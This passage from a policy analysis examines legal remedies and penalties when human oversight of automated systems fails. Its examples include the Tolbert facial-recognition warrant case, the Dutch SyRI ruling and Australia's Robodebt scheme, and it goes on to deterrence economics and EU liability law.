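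The centre warned in its report that the results were only leads, that investigators had to verify them independently and that nobody should use them in a court filing. The detective instead wrote in the search warrant application that police had received "an identification" through the centre, and did not mention facial recognition, the warning or the photographs of other people. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothing, and when officers searched Tolbert's flat they found a pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit.

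The trial judge excluded this evidence in January 2025, comparing the centre's report to a tip from an anonymous informant. In September the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *State v. Tolbert* (2025) because the judge had skipped the required steps. Under the Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defendant must first prove that the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. An omission can count as a false statement. The judge must then set aside the false material and decide whether the rest of the application would have justified a warrant.

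The appeals court also told the judge to consider whether the detective had hidden an important inference by presenting a "likely match" as an identification. Ohio's courts treat a hidden inference as more serious if it bears directly on the judge's decision and if the reasoning behind it is complex. A face match seems to meet both conditions. It supplied the suspect's name, and a judge who doesn't know software produced the name cannot ask how reliable it is.

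In January 2026 the trial judge excluded the evidence again, this time finding that the application contained deliberate or reckless falsehoods and that the rest of it was not enough for a warrant. Prosecutors appealed three days later, and the appeal was still pending in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026). Four groups, including the Innocence Project, argue in a brief for the defence, NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), that the detective "scrubbed his affidavit of any mention" of the technology.

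The prosecution says the application was truthful and sufficient. The detectives had compared the stills with other pictures of Tolbert, and by their account he was on parole at the address they were already watching. If he was, that strongly corroborates the match, because a random lookalike would be very unlikely to live there. Tolbert's lawyers replied that a police database report did not show that address. The software may well have found the right man, but the evidence could still be inadmissible because of what the detective told the judge.

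Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that nearly every user agreement for facial recognition software includes a warning to police, like the one in the centre's report, that a match is only a starting point. Detectives elsewhere who call a match an identification could therefore face the same objection.

Excluding evidence gives detectives a reason to be open about a match. It doesn't help innocent people whose homes police search without finding anything, because there is no evidence to exclude. It can also let a guilty person go free, and much of the harm then falls on the victim's family.

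The remedy also depends on the defence knowing that police used the technology. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors in *State v. Arteaga* to give the defence details of the facial recognition system behind an identification, including its error rates. The court did not exclude any evidence, but without such details a defence lawyer would struggle to show that a warrant application was misleading.

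### Programmes that courts ended

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, tax and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights organisations and two well-known writers sued the state in 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise learn to evade it, so the judges could not verify how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

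The state pointed out that a flag only led officials to look into a case. The court found that a flag could still seriously affect someone's private life, and it left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. The case is therefore about transparency. Even if officials had investigated every flag carefully, the system would still have been unlawful, because nobody outside the government could have tested the model.

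The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment awarded no compensation to people SyRI had flagged. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more financial damage with much simpler software. From 2016, it compared the income that benefit claimants reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the ones when they had rightly claimed benefits. The scheme then treated the apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could prove otherwise.

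Staff used to check such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The new scheme left that work to claimants, many of whom no longer had payslips from years before. A caseworker reviewing one of these debts could have seen that a yearly average is weak evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Some human reviewers recognised the problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. These rulings helped the individual claimants. The department did not appeal, but the people with the power to stop the scheme ignored the rulings' implications and continued it for everyone else.

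In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, because the law required evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight. By then the scheme had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people, and the government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

The government agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, or less than A$300 per person on average. In September 2025, after a royal commission uncovered more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

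### How long the remedies took, and who paid

| Case | Main ground | Time to remedy | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, second fine | No proper human intervention, among other breaches | 2 years from the rider's death | The company |
| Dutch tax authority, first fine | Unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality | Nearly 8 years from when it should have deleted the data | The Dutch state |
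| Rite Aid | Alleged failures to test, train and monitor | 11 years from first use | No fine or compensation |
| Williams | Settled claim of wrongful arrest | 4 years and 5 months from the arrest | City of Detroit |
| Tolbert | Misleading warrant application | 11 months from the search to the first ruling; appeal pending in June 2026 | The prosecution lost its evidence |
| SyRI | Lack of transparency | 6 years from the law's start | No compensation |
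| Robodebt | Lack of legal basis | 5 years to the first settlement, 9 to the second | The Australian state |

Several remedies came after the deployer had stopped the practice at issue. Rite Aid had switched off its cameras more than three years before the ban, and the Dutch tax authority had stopped using nationality in its risk model before either fine. The SyRI ruling ended a system still in use, but only because organisations with lawyers sued on behalf of people who mostly did not know that the software had flagged them.

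When a public body pays, the money comes from taxpayers. The Dutch fines, for example, moved money from one part of the state to another. The officials involved rarely pay anything. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers in 44 large jurisdictions contributed 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases from 2006 to 2011. If Osorio wins against Kilmer, the detective's employer or its insurer will probably pay.

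The wrongly accused person is usually the first to suffer when oversight fails. In another case in the Jacksonville area, sheriff's officers arrested a 38-year-old father after a facial recognition match. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls him "Nick" and puts the cost to him at $45,000. A court order also separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but the police report remained.

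## What consequences should apply when oversight falls short?

Compensation should match the victim's loss, but a penalty has to exceed what the deployer gains by neglecting oversight, by enough to allow for the chance that nobody finds out.

### How large a penalty has to be

A deployer that cares only about money will keep its reviewers if:

p × F > S

Here p is the yearly chance that a regulator detects and penalises the neglect, F is the penalty, and S is what the deployer saves each year.

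Suppose a deployer saves €300,000 a year by cutting five reviewers. To outweigh the saving, the penalty must exceed €15 million if the yearly chance of detection is 2%, or €3 million if it is 10%. At 2%, the deployer would go 50 years, on average, before anyone caught it, and would have saved €15 million by then.

| Yearly chance of detection | Average wait until detection | Penalty must exceed |
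|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | €15 million |
| 5% | 20 years | €6 million |
| 10% | 10 years | €3 million |
| 25% | 4 years | €1.2 million |

If a breach has a 2% chance of being detected, an authority would have to impose the EU AI Act's usual maximum fine of €15 million every time it found one just to cancel out what a deployer saves by cutting five reviewers. For a deployer that cut ten, the fine would have to be €30 million, which the Act allows only if the deployer's turnover is at least €1 billion.

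Economists have long recognised that a regulator can make up for a lower chance of detection with heavier penalties. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the modern form of this idea to Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 for very high fines and few inspectors because inspectors cost money, while fines only transfer it. The argument is weaker when offenders cannot pay or are strongly averse to risk. *Deterrence*, a review of research on criminal punishment, also finds far more evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Organisations may respond differently from individual offenders, but a regulator that audits more deployers can at least achieve the same deterrence with lower fines, which courts are more likely to uphold. Raising the share of deployers audited each year from 2% to 10% would take at least 80 more audits a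 year in a population of 1,000.

Those audits have to be accurate. If auditors pass 30% of the deployers whose review is inadequate and wrongly fault 10% of those whose review is sound, the penalty in the 10% case must exceed €5 million instead of €3 million. Both mistakes weaken deterrence, because a deployer has less reason to pay for reviewers if it may escape a fine without them or be fined despite having them.

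The condition shows how to stop deployers from cutting reviewers, but not whether doing so is worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the five reviewers prevented €1 million of harm a year, the fine at 10% detection would be €10 million. If they prevented only €100,000, the fine would be €1 million, and the deployer would still cut them. Under this approach, cutting them would be right because the deployer would save more than others would lose. That reasoning requires putting a monetary value on a wrongful arrest, and the person arrested never agreed to bear that harm for the deployer's savings.

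### Why fines deter public bodies poorly

When a benefits agency is fined, taxpayers pay, while the manager who cut the reviewers gets credit for that year's saving and may have left by the time the fine arrives. The ICO (2022) said that fines on public bodies come out of the budget for services, so the victims of a breach "get punished twice". For two years, the ICO largely replaced these fines with published reprimands.

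The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) found that the office had fined public bodies £1.2 million during the trial, and estimated that the total could have reached £23.2 million under its earlier approach. Nearly half of the data protection officers surveyed in central government reported new or improved processes as a result of the policy. Outside central government, however, several said it was harder to argue for resources once the threat of a fine had faded. Fines therefore seem to have had some effect on public bodies, if only by helping staff who wanted to comply. The ICO's own economists carried out the review and relied heavily on what officials told them, so it is weak evidence of how much the protection of people's data improved.

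The ICO kept the policy. In *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), it reserved fines for the most egregious breaches and named other ways to apply pressure, such as going to senior officials or parliamentary committees. A chief constable may well fear a €3 million fine less than losing a system or having to explain its failure to elected politicians. But these threats, too, work only if someone is likely to discover the neglect.

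### Who should bear the consequence?

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the operator closest to it, even if that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators for shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's original safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled in self-driving mode. Within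 days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

A face recognition operator who has only a blurred still and a list of lookalikes is in a similar position to those plant operators. Punishing the operator for a wrong match would not change the threshold, the picture quality or the caseload. Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not legal liability, and doesn't claim that operators are always blameless.

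Personal liability makes sense when an officer ignores a clear rule. A detective who reads that a match is only a lead, then calls it an identification in a warrant application, has the information and control that the plant operators lacked. A fine on the police force may never affect that detective. It would be fair to hold an officer personally responsible if the rule was clear and the officer knew it and had the time and authority to follow it. If a manager has set a target of 200 fraud flags a day, the officer lacks the time, and the manager should be held responsible. Damages are a poor way to hold officers responsible, since American officers almost never pay them personally. Discipline, or losing permission to request searches, would be harder to pass on to an employer.

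For most failures, it is better to hold the deploying organisation liable than individuals. The organisation chooses the threshold, the staffing and the targets, and it keeps the savings. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suggests that an organisation that expects to pay for the full harm will take the right amount of care, which includes supervising its staff. Making it liable also means the victim doesn't have to work out who made the mistake. Alvi Choudhury would otherwise have to choose between a search operator, an investigator and the officers from another force who arrested him.

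The provider should bear the cost of faults that the deployer could not reasonably find or fix, such as a bias the provider knew about and did not disclose. If a police force sets the match threshold below the minimum in the instructions, the force is responsible for the resulting false matches. Where both contributed, the victim could claim from the deployer, which could then recover a share from the provider. A small deployer may struggle to do so if the provider's contract excludes such claims, so the law would have to limit those clauses.

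### What should trigger it?

Polinsky and Shavell describe a shipper that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. A regulator can penalise the shipper for using the tank, or only if the tank causes a spill. The penalty for using the tank can be smaller because most substandard tanks never leak. If poor review led to one wrongful arrest every 20 years, a penalty triggered only by an arrest would have to be 20 times as large as a yearly penalty for the poor review to deter equally.

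Procedural failures, such as using an untrained reviewer or keeping no log, are the easiest to penalise. But deployers can easily fake compliance by buying an hour of training and appointing a reviewer who has no time to do the job.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that regulators have to rely on this trigger because they can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could overrule the system when it mattered. Bauer adds that this ability fades fastest when the system is good and reviewers seldom need it. The paper cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

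Bauer proposes that firms promise in their contracts to pay customers if the work fails. Only a firm with capable people behind its AI could afford to promise a large payment. If customers can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be twice the loss to compensate them on average, for the same reason that a fine must rise when fewer violations are detected. But English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as such an interest.

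Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which could benefit if companies came to believe they must certify their oversight. The point about procedure is still sound. The claim that nobody can observe capability goes too far for face matching, because it can be measured by planting errors. A contract between a supplier and its customer also pays nothing to the person arrested unless it gives that person a claim.

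A regulator could therefore penalise deployers whose reviewers perform poorly on tests. Deployers would respond by choosing easy test cases, putting their best staff on the test, or telling reviewers to reject anything doubtful. A reviewer who rejects every match catches every false one, so the regulator would have to count wrongly rejected matches as well as choose the cases itself. Penalties based on test results work much less well for fraud flags and risk scores, where the right answer may never emerge.

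An advantage of penalising only harm is that the regulator does not have to define good oversight. A deployer that finds a cheaper way to avoid wrongful arrests is free to use it. But a deployer can also avoid the penalty by hiding the harm. It can leave searches unlogged, so that no one connects an arrest with the software, or settle with the victim on condition of secrecy. It can also avoid the penalty by handing the work to a contractor too poor to pay. Some wrongful arrests never come to light because the person arrested has no alibi.

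The consequence should depend on what triggers it. Missing logs justify a modest fine and a presumption against the deployer in any later claim. A failed performance test is a reason to suspend the system until the staff pass, even if no one has been hurt. Harm should trigger compensation regardless of what the deployer's records show.

### Which remedies help whom?

Suspending a system stops further errors at once and takes away a tool the deployer wanted, which makes suspension effective against public bodies. But it can also harm people the system was helping. Turning off a tool that warns of domestic violence could leave women unprotected unless officers have another way to assess the risk to them. And if every reported fault led to suspension, staff would have a reason not to report faults. A regulator could reduce that problem by letting a deployer that reports its own fault keep the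 system running under tighter checks, provided the fault is not dangerous.

Excluding evidence fits best where an officer misled a judge about a match, because it removes what the officer gained by doing so. Excluding it over a missing training certificate would free guilty people because of a lapse that may have had no effect.

When a test shows that reviewers miss most errors, the outputs they approved last year are also suspect. Someone should reopen those cases, starting with those of people still in prison, in debt or on a watchlist. British police, who had about 216,000 possible matches in a year, could not recheck every search, but they might be able to recheck the ones that led to an arrest. Rechecking requires the logs, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping them could expire before anyone finds the fault.

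People can't contest an error they don't know about, so the other remedies depend on notice. Notice also makes detection more likely. Polinsky and Shavell point out that private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, and that society needs public inspectors when they don't. If a deployer has to tell people about a wrong match, they can pursue some of the cases that a regulator would otherwise have to find. Police could delay notice during an investigation, but by a fixed date they would have to give it or ask a judge for more time.

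Compensation without proof of fault would help people harmed by a careful deployer. In England, the police must justify an arrest, but reasonable suspicion can be enough, so an innocent person may be lawfully arrested and receive nothing. Polinsky and Shavell give another reason for liability without fault. A driver who must pay only when careless has no reason to drive less, even though every mile carries some risk. Similarly, a police force that pays only for careless searches has no reason to consider whether it runs too many.

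Compensating people for wrongful arrests could cost a modest amount. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest and each arrest cost £20,000 in compensation, British forces would pay about £2 a search, or some £580,000 a year. Nobody knows the true rate, and a compensation scheme would be one way to measure it.

Reversing the burden of proof is a smaller step. The deployer would still escape liability if it had overseen the system properly, but it would have to prove that it had. This is fair because the deployer holds the logs, and a missing record would then hurt the deployer's case instead of helping it. The change helps claimants less when the deployer has kept good records of worthless checks, unless the court also asks for evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

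### What EU liability law leaves open

The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have been a partial solution. Victims' claims would still have depended on someone being at fault, but according to Digital Policy Alert, the proposal would have eased evidence requirements for victims, let courts order providers to disclose evidence, and presumed causation under certain conditions.

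The proposed directive would have helped less with failures of human review than it might appear. Its recitals excluded harm caused by a human assessment where the AI had only supplied information or advice, on the grounds that a person's mistake is no harder to trace then than when no AI is involved. Thames Valley Police defends Choudhury's arrest by pointing to its officers' own assessment. An EU police force that made the same defence could have argued that the directive did not apply.

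The European Commission formally withdrew the proposed AI liability directive in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). IPWatchdog reported in August 2025 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had argued that the directive would have led to different rules in each country. Parliament's internal market committee had already called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

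Some members of the Parliament want it back. In an October 2026 debate, a commissioner replied that national governments had been reluctant and that existing laws covered parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

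That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. DataGuidance (2024) notes that it treats developers of AI software as manufacturers. Bauer adds that it includes duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that can help when technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Most software that police forces already run therefore falls under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it.

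The larger gap is in the harms it covers. The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, says that privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss should not by themselves trigger liability. Someone who lost benefits because of a wrong fraud flag therefore could not use it to recover the money. Someone wrongly arrested by police might have a claim if the arrest caused a medically certified psychological injury, but would also need to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. The provider could respond that the officers should have checked the software's output.

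A warning that matches are only leads would not by itself protect the provider, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A victim would need to show more than that a police force was running an outdated algorithm, since a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

A deployer is liable under this directive only if it also acts as a manufacturer or supplier, for example by substantially modifying the software and putting the new version into service. Cutting reviewers does not modify the software, so victims have to use national law or the GDPR, which the directive leaves untouched. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and an organisation that broke its rules avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the damage. The claimant must still prove the breach and the damage it caused. If a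 trained official actually considered the case but got it wrong, there may be no breach.

### Would heavy sanctions make oversight worse?

Reviewers who fear punishment may protect themselves instead of the public. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take excessive precautions when a court might wrongly find them at fault. In the earlier live camera example, a reviewer who rejected 20% of true alerts instead of 5% would miss 18 of the 90 wanted people, rather than four or five. Fear can also lead reviewers to defer to the system, because an official who wrongly overrides a risk score has nobody else to blame, while one who follows it can point to the score.

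This is a good argument against punishing individual reviewers for honest mistakes but a weaker one against penalising their employer. An employer judged on both kinds of error gains nothing by frightening its staff into rejecting everything. Reviewers could also be protected from discipline for any decision they reached by following the rules and recording what they looked at, including decisions to overrule the system.

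The other worry is that deployers will give up useful systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said in the October debate that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. If a company can profit from a system only while the system's victims bear the losses, society loses nothing when the company withdraws it.

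That reply is less convincing for public bodies. A charger company earns money from every working charger it sells, so it can weigh that income against the damage. A police force earns nothing when it catches a burglar. If it had to pay for every error, it might stop running searches that do more good for other people than harm. A government could pay most of the compensation from a central fund and charge the force a share large enough for its managers to notice. The force would then be less likely to abandon useful searches, but it would also have a weaker incentive to prevent harmful ones.
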